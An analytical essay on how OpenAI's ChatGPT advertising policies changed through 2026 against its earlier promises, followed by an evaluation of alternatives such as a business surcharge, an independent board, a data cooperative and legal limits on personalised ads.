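| Past chats | Help to choose ads unless the user objects | Same, but not at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | No change |
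| Audience | Logged-in adults | Logged-out users as well | Stretched |
| Ranking | Most relevant ad first | Relevance and advertisers' bids | Stretched |
| Sensitive topics | No ads near health, mental health or politics | No ads near personal health, mental health or politics; some health and finance advertisers allowed elsewhere | Stretched |
| Reports to advertisers | Totals such as views and clicks | Totals that also cover purchases | Held, but OpenAI now collects more |
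| Targeting | "Guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" | Customer lists, with a minimum size | Stretched |
| Format | A box below the answer | Also image ads and chats with a sponsor's agent | Left alone |

### The promises that held

Nobody has produced good evidence that an advertiser has changed one of ChatGPT's answers. In August, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, OpenAI restated its rule that ads don't influence answers and its promise to keep conversations private from advertisers. The audit with simulated users found that ads were clearly separated from answers, and SE Ranking's figures showed little sign that buying an ad gets a company mentioned in an answer.

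Outsiders can't check the privacy promise in the same way. A class action filed in California in May alleges that ChatGPT's website passed the topics of people's queries, along with user IDs and email addresses, to Meta and Google, two of the world's largest advertising companies, through their tracking tools. The allegation is unproven and doesn't concern the ad system itself.

In an email dated 30 April, OpenAI told users that it also gives partners limited data, such as email addresses and cookie IDs, to promote its own products on sites like Instagram, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. WIRED found the setting that allows this already switched on for two free accounts but not for paying users. OpenAI says it doesn't share what people write in their chats, and users can switch the setting off. Most people never look at such settings, which weakens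 the January assurance that "you control how your data is used", though the sharing doesn't break any promise about conversations.

In its February announcement, OpenAI said only that free users who opted out of ads would get fewer daily messages. It now warns on its help page that they may also lose image generation and deep research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, can't opt out, so to avoid ads they have to move to a more expensive plan or return to the free one and opt out there.

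### Logged-out users

In April, ChatGPT began showing ads to people who hadn't logged in. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reported that OpenAI had not announced the change and still stated on its website that logged-out users would not see ads in the first phase of testing. A spokesperson had said in February that the next round of tests would include them, but for a time OpenAI's practice contradicted its own published page, the closest it has come to clearly breaking its rules.

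OpenAI declined to explain the change to AdExchanger, but it probably wanted the extra ad space that logged-out visitors provide. An advertising executive told the publication that many companies in the pilot couldn't spend their budgets because ChatGPT showed too few ads. OpenAI had already cut the minimum spend from $200,000 to $50,000.

The change also weakened the protection for children. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, but it can't apply that rule to a 15-year-old who hasn't logged in. It shows logged-out visitors only ads that suit all ages, which limits what a child might see but is a weaker rule than showing ads only to logged-in adults.

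This change, however, bears less on Hitzig's main worry than any other change does. A logged-out visitor has no stored chats or memories, so the system can use little more than the current conversation. OpenAI loosened a rule under commercial pressure, much as she predicted, but the new ads are contextual and don't draw on the archive she wrote about.

### Letting bids outrank relevance

In February OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers were competing, it would first show the ad "most relevant to your chat". Its help page now lists "relevance and advertiser bids" among the factors that determine which ad appears.

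In the invented mattress auction, the budget shop had a relevance of 0.80 and won with a score of 2.80, ahead of the luxury brand, which had a relevance of 0.40. If the luxury brand raises its maximum bid from $5.00 to $7.50, its score becomes 7.50 × 0.40 = 3.00, so it wins and pays 2.80 / 0.40 = $7.00 a click. The user then sees an ad half as relevant as the one she would have seen under the February rule.

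OpenAI's published reasons mostly concern charging by the click, which it introduced alongside the original charge per thousand views. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), it argued that a click can show that an ad was relevant and helped someone move forward. That is a fair reason to charge by the click, but it doesn't justify showing a less relevant ad because its advertiser bid more. A better defence of using bids is that advertisers can afford to bid more when many of the people who click go on to buy, so bids partly reflect what people want. But bids also reflect profit margins, which are of no use to the user.

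OpenAI described the original ranking as how it would choose ads "during the test", so replacing it broke no lasting commitment. But in January it also promised to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue, and an auction that multiplies them by revenue doesn't do that.

### Health, finance and personal distress

OpenAI has changed its rules on who may advertise, and beside which conversations, more often than its other advertising rules. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* counts four changes in the five months to August. In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. It opened its ad pilot to more financial companies in May, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. In July it set out which health and finance categories qualify and where,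 and on 10 August it added housing and job listings.

The eligible health businesses include insurers, dentists, hospitals and sellers of supplements. OpenAI reviews these advertisers individually. It still bans political ads and ads for legal advice, and keeps ads away from conversations about a user's own health. An insurer's ad might now appear when a user asks how insurance deductibles work, but it should not appear when a user describes a new diagnosis.

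OpenAI calls the narrower rule a "more precise approach". This is partly fair, because a ban on every conversation that touches on health would also cover questions about electric toothbrushes. But the February wording ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", which readers would have taken to include medical and financial advice. The narrower rule also relies more on software to distinguish general questions from personal ones.

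SE Ranking found ads on prompts about news and politics, but this is weaker evidence of a breach of the advertising rules than it first seemed. Search Engine Journal points out that many of those prompts asked about newspaper subscriptions. SE Ranking's comparison with Google on healthcare was also loose, because it tested Google with different prompts, chosen as likely to trigger ads.

In one respect OpenAI's rules have become more protective. A June version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* defines "personal vulnerability" to include grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship. In October OpenAI said its safeguards help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). None of this was in the January and February texts. If the safeguards work, the woman in Chicago should see no ads while discussing her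 divorce. But like the rule on health, the safeguards cover only where ads appear.

### Measuring what people buy

At launch, OpenAI told users that advertisers would receive only totals, "such as number of views or clicks". These totals now also include purchases and sign-ups. AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI’s New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth* explains that they can also cover earlier steps, such as putting a product in an online basket. OpenAI kept its promise about what advertisers learn, because "such as" did not limit the totals to views and clicks, but it never promised to limit what it learns from advertisers.

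OpenAI gives two reasons for tracking purchases. Asad Awan, who works on its ads, told AdExchanger that the company doesn't want advertisers to take a risk and get no return. OpenAI also argues that better information about results helps it show more relevant ads. Both reasons are plausible. According to OpenAI, by the end of August most campaigns were either billed by the click or set to aim for outcomes such as sales.

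Outside companies have also begun to test whether the ads cause purchases. One method is to show ads in some regions but not others and compare sales. In October OpenAI said it was exploring such experiments with three partners. One of them, WorkMagic, had found a statistically significant increase in sales for Dose, a wellness brand, with new customers making 67% of the extra purchases. This is an early sign that labelled ads in ChatGPT can change what people buy. However, WorkMagic sells such measurements, the size of the increase was not reported, and the result can't show whether anyone regretted the purchase.

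In February, OpenAI promised guardrails against "narrow" targeting. Advertisers can now aim ads at their own customers, which few users would have expected from that promise, but the minimum of 25,000 people is the kind of guardrail OpenAI described.

### Sponsored Agents and image ads

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an ad, a user can start a labelled conversation inside ChatGPT with a chatbot that represents the advertiser. The user can explain what matters to them, ask questions and then follow a link to the advertiser's website. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that the test covers selected advertisers in the United States. OpenAI says these conversations are separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the chat where the ad appeared.

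OpenAI had prepared users for Sponsored Agents by writing in January that people might "soon" be able to ask an ad questions before buying. eMarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reported that OpenAI was already planning conversational ads with the advertising company Smartly in the spring. eMarketer thought opening these ads in a separate window could help keep users' trust. Sponsored Agents therefore break no promise, and ChatGPT's answers remain independent of ads.

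Sponsored Agents bring a more persuasive kind of advertising into ChatGPT. In the e-book experiment, a chatbot that argued for sponsored books steered far more people to them than a search engine did, even with a label and a warning. The parallel isn't exact, because those people hadn't chosen to talk to a salesperson, whereas someone who clicks an ad and opens a sponsor's chat knows roughly what to expect. OpenAI also hasn't published the instructions that Sponsored Agents follow, and some may do little more than answer questions about delivery.

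A Sponsored Agent could also learn things that OpenAI's privacy rule keeps from advertisers. If the rule on messages to advertisers also covers Sponsored Agents, the mattress company can't read what the woman in Chicago told ChatGPT about her divorce. But its agent might ask why she needs a new bed, and she might tell it, since many people would find it natural to keep talking the way they had just been talking to ChatGPT.

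The image ads, which OpenAI announced on 5 October, are a smaller change. While ChatGPT is generating a picture, the user sees several labelled images from one advertiser, which disappear when the user's own picture is ready. Previously, an ad consisted of a headline, a short description, a picture and a link, and Digiday found that this format had barely changed since launch. The new format doesn't break OpenAI's promises, because the company had said only that it would "start" with ads at the bottom of answers. But the free option without ads may exclude image generation, so people who want to make pictures without seeing ads may have to pay.

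### Outside companies that sell the space

OpenAI first dealt directly with a small group of advertisers. By May it had added large advertising agencies and technology companies such as Adobe and Criteo, and had opened a website where businesses could buy ads themselves. By 21 October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software advertisers use to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, followed in November. The Information reported that OpenAI's own system still controls the ads.

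In *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Awan said of the arrangement with outside sellers, "They’re bringing the budgets and we control the decisioning." OpenAI matches the ads itself because it doesn't share the conversation. By that account, the deals are consistent with the privacy promise. If outside companies chose the ads, the promise would be much harder to keep, since those companies would need to know what the user was discussing.

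The deals may also weaken OpenAI's February commitment to be deliberate about whom it let advertise. OpenAI's *Advertising terms* now require outside sellers to vet the advertisers they bring, using "reasonable processes" to check that each one exists, holds any licence it needs and complies with the law. OpenAI can still reject an ad, but companies that earn money by bringing in more advertisers now do part of the checking.

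In April advertisers complained that there was too little ad space to buy, but the deals show that by November OpenAI was looking for help to fill the space it had. For now it needs more advertisers more than it needs extra ads in each conversation, so it is under less pressure to loosen its rules on ad placement.

### Revenue, targets and trust

ChatGPT's ad business had an annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 million in March and $1 billion by 31 August, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure follows one of the busiest shopping days of the year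 and may not last.

OpenAI's reported ad revenue target for 2026 is $2.5 billion. Nate Elliott, an analyst at eMarketer, said in late summer that it would be "all but impossible" to reach. A rough calculation supports him. If the run rate climbed steadily between the reported dates and then stayed at $3 billion through December, ads would bring in about $0.9 billion this year, a little over a third of the target. OpenAI has passed the target only if the $2.5 billion referred to a run rate rather than revenue for the year.

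The reported target for ad revenue in 2030 is $100 billion. To reach that from $3 billion, ad revenue would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year for four years. With today's 1.2 billion weekly users, $100 billion would be about $83 per person a year, compared with $2.50 at the current rate. Fidji Simo expected ads to remain a minority of revenue, which would then require OpenAI to earn more than $200 billion in total.

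User growth can't close a gap that large. OpenAI would have to show each person many more ads or charge much more for each one, and advertisers pay more for ads that lead to sales. That gives OpenAI a reason to use more of what it knows about each user, which is the pressure Hitzig described. Its losses add to that pressure. Before the ads began, internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, and $0.9 billion would cover about 6% of that.

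OpenAI justifies the expansion partly by pointing to users' trust. In March it reported that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. In June its head of advertising, David Dugan, said that the share of people who dismiss an ad had halved since launch, according to the marketing agency Noble Studios, and that ads hadn't measurably changed how people use the app. In August OpenAI said only that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong".

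These figures make a large loss of trust unlikely, since angry users would probably have left or used ChatGPT less. It's hard to conclude more from them because OpenAI hasn't published its trust scores or explained how it measures them. The fall in dismissals could mean that the ads have become more relevant, or that people have stopped noticing them. One logged-out user told AdExchanger that she wouldn't have noticed the ads if she hadn't read about them in the news.

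### Regulators and outdated pages

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have brought a case specifically over ChatGPT's ads. The closest step is the June subpoena from 42 attorneys general, which covers advertising among other things.

A regulator examining the ads might begin with OpenAI's own web pages, because some of their older wording would lead users to think the limits are tighter than they are. By August, OpenAI had updated its February announcement three times to report early results and new countries, but had kept the sentence that rules out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics". Search Engine Journal noticed that this no longer matched the policy. Five months after OpenAI had publicised purchase tracking, the October help page still described "this early test", in which advertisers receive figures such as views and clicks.

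The FTC's cases against Facebook rested largely on differences between what the company told users and what it did. OpenAI is in a better position than Facebook was because it publishes its current ad policies and logs changes to them. But it wrote those policies for advertisers, and few people who confide in ChatGPT will read them.

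## Paying for wide access without relying on unchecked ads

Hitzig accepts ads as a way to pay for AI, which is expensive to run. In the text that DT Next published, she says the two outcomes she fears most are a technology that manipulates the people who use it for free and one that benefits only the few who can afford it. The top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month, more than ten times the price of a standard Netflix subscription.

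Most people would lose less without ads than those prices suggest. ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it carried any ads, and the cheapest paid plan costs $8 a month. If the ads disappeared, OpenAI would be more likely to tighten the limits on free use than to charge everyone $200. Tighter limits would still hurt people who can't spare $8.

OpenAI similarly argued in January that who gets powerful AI will determine whether it expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. By then it had launched the cheap Go plan in 171 countries, and it said ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. In February it added that the Free and Go plans need a lot of infrastructure, which ads help to fund.

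These announcements don't give the cost of free access or commit the advertising income to it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money supports free users. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, said in January that the ads felt early and that OpenAI perhaps needed the revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI could both need the revenue and use it to support free access.

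### Why Anthropic can do without ads

*Claude is a space to think* explains why Anthropic refuses to run ads. Its main example resembles the case of the woman in Chicago. When a user mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without ads can look for the cause, such as stress or habits, while one with ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they would reward it for getting people to use Claude longer and more often. It concedes that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of these problems.

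The company earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. To widen access, it offers non-profits a discount, trains educators in more than 60 countries and invests in smaller models for its free service. It may also consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices.

Hitzig replies that Claude is much smaller and earns its money differently, and scale does matter. If each free user cost a hypothetical $5 a year to serve, 20 million of them would cost $100 million and a billion would cost $5 billion. But Anthropic's example also supports one of her own proposals, because its paying customers, many of them businesses, cover the cost of a free service without advertising.

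Anthropic's policy is no more binding than OpenAI's. Anthropic promises only to be transparent about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach". Hitzig, who now works for Anthropic, dismisses OpenAI's rules as "a blog post of principles", but that description also fits Anthropic's policy.

### A surcharge on business customers

Hitzig's first proposal is a cross-subsidy, which uses income from one group of customers to pay for service to another. A business that uses AI on a large scale for valuable work that employees once did would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. Her example is a property website that uses AI to write its listings.

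At present the surcharge would not have to raise much per user. At the $1 billion run rate OpenAI announced in August, ads were bringing in less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. At December's $3 billion rate, the figure is about $2.50.

The surcharge needed to replace the advertising income equals that income divided by the revenue from business customers. The table assumes three levels of business revenue. The middle one matches the run rate that *First Person Singularities, Epistemic Supply Chains, and Load Bearing Euphemisms* reports for Anthropic's whole business. That source is weak because it is an automated news summary.

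| Advertising income to replace | Surcharge on $10 billion of business revenue | On $30 billion | On $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion (run rate in August) | 10% | 3.3% | 1% |
| $2.5 billion (reported target for 2026) | 25% | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| $3 billion (run rate in early December) | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| $100 billion (reported target for 2030) | 1,000% | 333% | 100% |

With $30 billion of business revenue, replacing the revenue from August's ads would add about $3,300 to a company's annual AI bill of $100,000, an increase many businesses would barely notice. The 2030 target would be harder to replace. According to the same news summary, it assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 per user.

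The table also assumes that businesses buy as much AI as before. Suppose instead that each percentage point of surcharge reduces their use by 1% of its original level. A surcharge of s then raises s × (1 − s) of the original business revenue. Raising 10% of that revenue requires a surcharge of 11.3%. The maximum is 25% of that revenue, at a surcharge of 50%, so replacing $100 billion of ad revenue would take at least $400 billion of original business revenue.

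But a surcharge only has to cover the cost of free access, not everything OpenAI hopes to earn from ads. At the hypothetical cost of $5 a user, a billion free users would cost $5 billion, which would require a surcharge of about 17% on $30 billion, before allowing for any fall in use. The access argument therefore supports an advertising business large enough to pay for the free service, but not one of $100 billion unless free users become far more expensive to serve.

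### What happened to the telephone fund

Hitzig's precedent is the Universal Service Fund, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, oversees under a 1996 law. Clement (2026) explains how it works in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling. Each quarter the FCC sets a percentage by dividing the fund's expected spending by the revenue phone companies expect from interstate and international services. Every company pays that percentage of its own revenue and may pass the cost on to its customers. The money supports rural networks, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It also pays for Lifeline, which usually takes $9.25 a month off the phone bills of people on low incomes.

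The fund authorised about $8.45 billion of support in 2025, of which $923 million went to Lifeline, according to longform.social. More than four in five Lifeline subscribers said they would lose service entirely without it, in an industry association survey described in Broadband Breakfast's *Lifeline Subscribers Rely on Benefit for Healthcare, Employment* (2026). But Lifeline had only 8.2 million subscribers in March 2026, about 22% of the 37.6 million eligible households, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund’s Lifeline Program and High Cost Program*. A surcharge that paid for ChatGPT's free plan would avoid this low enrollment, because nobody has to apply for the free plan or prove that they are poor.

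The cost of the telephone fund is a warning, however. *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the rate charged on phone companies' revenue was 37.6% in the first quarter of 2026, and that the FCC has proposed 48.3% for the first quarter of 2027, the third record in a row. The first part of this increase came from falling revenue, not rising spending. The companies' projected revenue fell from $7.60 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $7.22 billion in the third, according to tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025) and *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026). Based on the figures in those notices, the fund needed slightly less money in the third quarter, about $2.00 billion instead of $2.06 billion, but the rate still rose to 38.8%.

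A surcharge on AI might not work if it covered too little of the market. Companies can download capable open-weight models and run them on their own computers, which leaves no AI bill to surcharge. People would also argue about which uses count as what Hitzig calls "high-value labour at scale". If OpenAI imposed the surcharge alone, customers could move to Anthropic or Google, so a law would probably have to cover every provider.

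The fund's legal troubles show how precise such a law would need to be. The Supreme Court upheld the fund 6–3 in 2025, according to CCMI's *BATTLE OVER UNIVERSAL SERVICE FUND RENEWED IN 2026* (2026). But in October 2026, Clement and her colleagues on the Fifth Circuit held that the FCC had broken the law by creating the company that runs the fund, because Congress had never specifically authorised it to do so. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, note that the ruling directly affects only one quarter's rate but undermines the legal basis of a company that has run the fund for nearly 30 years. Consumer groups plan to challenge the ruling.

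Even a well-designed surcharge wouldn't remove the incentive that worries Hitzig, because OpenAI could take the money and keep selling ads for extra income. The law would have to attach a condition, such as giving the subsidy only to companies that don't use old chats to choose ads. Governments could also build AI models themselves and offer them to everyone, as Schneier on Security suggests, with taxpayers paying instead of advertisers. That would give people an alternative to ChatGPT but wouldn't change ChatGPT's ads.

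### A board that OpenAI would have to obey

Hitzig's second proposal is to keep the ads but give a board of independent experts and user representatives power over them. The board would decide which conversation data OpenAI may use for targeted ads, what counts as a material change of policy, and what the company must tell users.

In 2026, such a board could have ruled on whether a chat too sensitive to carry ads may still be used to choose later ones, which OpenAI's published rules leave open. It could also have reviewed the customer lists and the narrower rule on health before they took effect, and ordered OpenAI to correct its outdated help page.

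One precedent is German co-determination, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards that appoint and oversee managers at large companies. Even where workers hold half the seats, the chair normally comes from the shareholders' side and can break ties.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied the effects of worker seats using a 1994 reform that ended compulsory worker seats for newly founded smaller stock companies but kept them for existing ones. Companies with worker seats paid about the same wages and invested more, whereas critics of co-determination had feared that investment would fall. Workers held a third of the seats in these companies, not half.

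Volkswagen, which Hitzig mentions, gives workers half the seats on its supervisory board. Yet in 2015 it emerged that the company had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Worker representatives had no special reason to protect car buyers or people who breathe exhaust fumes. Users on an OpenAI board would at least represent the people whom the ads might manipulate, but many would also want to keep a generous free service and might accept more intrusive ads to pay for it.

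Hitzig's other precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that began taking cases in 2020. Meta must follow its rulings on particular posts but can reject its broader recommendations. By the board's own count, users sent it more than a million appeals in 2021. It decided 20 cases that year and overruled Meta in 14. The board has less influence over policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily.

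Appeals would work even less well for ads. Someone whose post disappears knows it's gone, but the woman in Chicago can't tell whether ChatGPT chose her mattress ad because of her divorce, so she wouldn't know she had anything to appeal. A board for ads would need the power to inspect OpenAI's records and set general policy from the start.

Hitzig doesn't explain how more than a billion users would choose their representatives. Facebook's votes drew at most 0.3% of its users, and a small organised group could capture an election with turnout that low. Drawing names by lot, as courts do for juries, would avoid that, though the people chosen would need time and pay to learn how the system works.

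Somebody must also be able to enforce the board's decisions. German law requires worker seats, so companies can't abolish them, whereas Meta set up its board voluntarily. If OpenAI created a board voluntarily and could dissolve it at will, users would have little more protection than Facebook's voting system gave them.

### A cooperative for conversations

Hitzig's third proposal is to put users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Her example is MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative for health data. Users can collect their hospital records and fitness-tracker data there, then share them with doctors, relatives or clinical trials, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. MIDATA encrypts the data, logs every access and lets people withdraw their data at any time, according to its *My Data*. Account holders can also join the cooperative.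 MIDATA's *Become a member* lists what members vote on, including the articles of association and the board of directors. Hitzig writes that members also elect the ethics board that reviews researchers' requests.

MIDATA shows that such an organisation can work, but not that it can work on a large scale. Its home page mentions prizes for one of its apps but doesn't give the number of account holders. The page also quotes a comparative study in which Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski judged that MIDATA's model "empowers the people involved the most". But those people chose to join and care about medical research, so they are easier to empower than ChatGPT users in general.

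Bietti, Etxeberria and colleagues (2021) interviewed people at several data cooperatives for *Data Cooperatives in Europe*. They found that the cooperatives tended to lack legal and policy support, and that grants alone were unlikely to cover the cost of developing and marketing software. Most of the cooperatives also let each person control their own data instead of deciding together about a shared pool, partly because data protection law makes pooling expensive. This is a problem for Hitzig's proposal, whose advantage over a privacy setting is that users would bargain with OpenAI as a group.

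Participation can be common in a small cooperative. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* describes READ-COOP, which runs Transkribus, an AI service that turns images of historical documents into text. On average, about 25% of its members attend the monthly meetings and 42% attend the annual one. These rates are far higher than the turnout in Facebook's votes, but people who join a cooperative to read old manuscripts have a stronger interest in how it is run than most users of a general chatbot would.

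A trust need not rely on all its users taking part in its governance. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* describes how a charity could hold British patients' records under the control of trustees. Patients could contribute their records without becoming voting members, and the charity could exclude drug companies or give them a separate class of vote. A trust for chats could similarly exclude advertisers and OpenAI.

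ChatGPT conversations are harder to lock away than health records. MIDATA can withhold a record until its owner approves a study, but OpenAI's software has to read a chat to answer it, and memory requires it to read old chats again. OpenAI would therefore keep its copy, and a trust could control only what else the company does with the chats. The trust also couldn't ask members about each ad, because the system runs an auction within moments of a message. Members would have to set standing rules, such as no use of anything they wrote about health, and auditors would have to check that OpenAI followed them.

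A cooperative would also have little money. If it received a tenth of the current $2.50 a year per user, a million members would bring in $250,000, which might pay for two or three staff. It could raise more by allowing more intrusive ads, but it would then face the same temptation as OpenAI. MIDATA avoids this by operating as a non-profit and treating data sharing more like blood donation than a sale. A cooperative of users also wouldn't represent the people they write about, such as the father whose daughter asks about his dementia medicine.

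The European Union's Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022, already recognises data cooperatives that help people negotiate terms before they agree to share data. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing*, written about the proposed Act, explains that individuals need this help because they often face a take-it-or-leave-it choice that they lack the expertise to judge. But the Act doesn't require a company like OpenAI to bargain with a cooperative.

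### Simpler limits on the ads

Lawmakers could achieve much of what Hitzig wants by allowing only contextual ads, which would require no new institution. OpenAI already runs its ads that way in most of Europe, so this is technically feasible. If dropping personalisation cut the income from each ad by 30%, another invented figure, the December run rate would fall from $3 billion to $2.1 billion. The loss would be 75 cents a year per user, and a 3% surcharge on $30 billion of business revenue would cover it.

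A contextual rule wouldn't protect someone who describes their troubles in the current chat, like the user short of money in the payday-loan tests, so lawmakers would have to deal with such cases separately. Schneier on Security suggests banning ads for dangerous products, such as cigarettes, and requiring companies to disclose paid endorsements.

Another option is to require users' consent before personalising ads, instead of leaving them to switch personalisation off. Few people change such settings, so far fewer would probably see personalised ads. This would protect poor users less if OpenAI rewarded consent with extra free messages, because they would have the most reason to accept.

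Some American states have gone beyond an opt-out for sensitive information. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) requires consent before a company processes health data for more than the service a person asked for. A 2024 Maryland law forbids companies from processing sensitive data, including data about health and religious beliefs, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. On a plain reading, both laws would restrict ads based on someone's medical fears, and Maryland's would also cover what people tell ChatGPT about their religious beliefs. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiles built with such data, though a chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't clearly meet its definition of a platform.

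These laws depend on sorting data into categories, and loneliness or a recent divorce may not fall into any of them. A legal duty of loyalty would be broader, barring companies from using people's data against their interests, much as a lawyer may not exploit a client's secrets. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for treating some technology companies this way. In 2018 Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act, which included such a duty, and has reintroduced it since, but Congress has not passed it.

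Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company funded by targeted ads can't easily be loyal to its users, because its directors also answer to shareholders who profit from those ads. This is a serious problem if loyalty means always putting users first. A narrower duty, not to profit from a user's distress or lapses of judgement, would allow most advertising but still cover the mattress ad timed for a bad night. To enforce it, a court would need to know why the system chose that ad on that night, so the law would also have to make OpenAI keep records showing this and hand them over.
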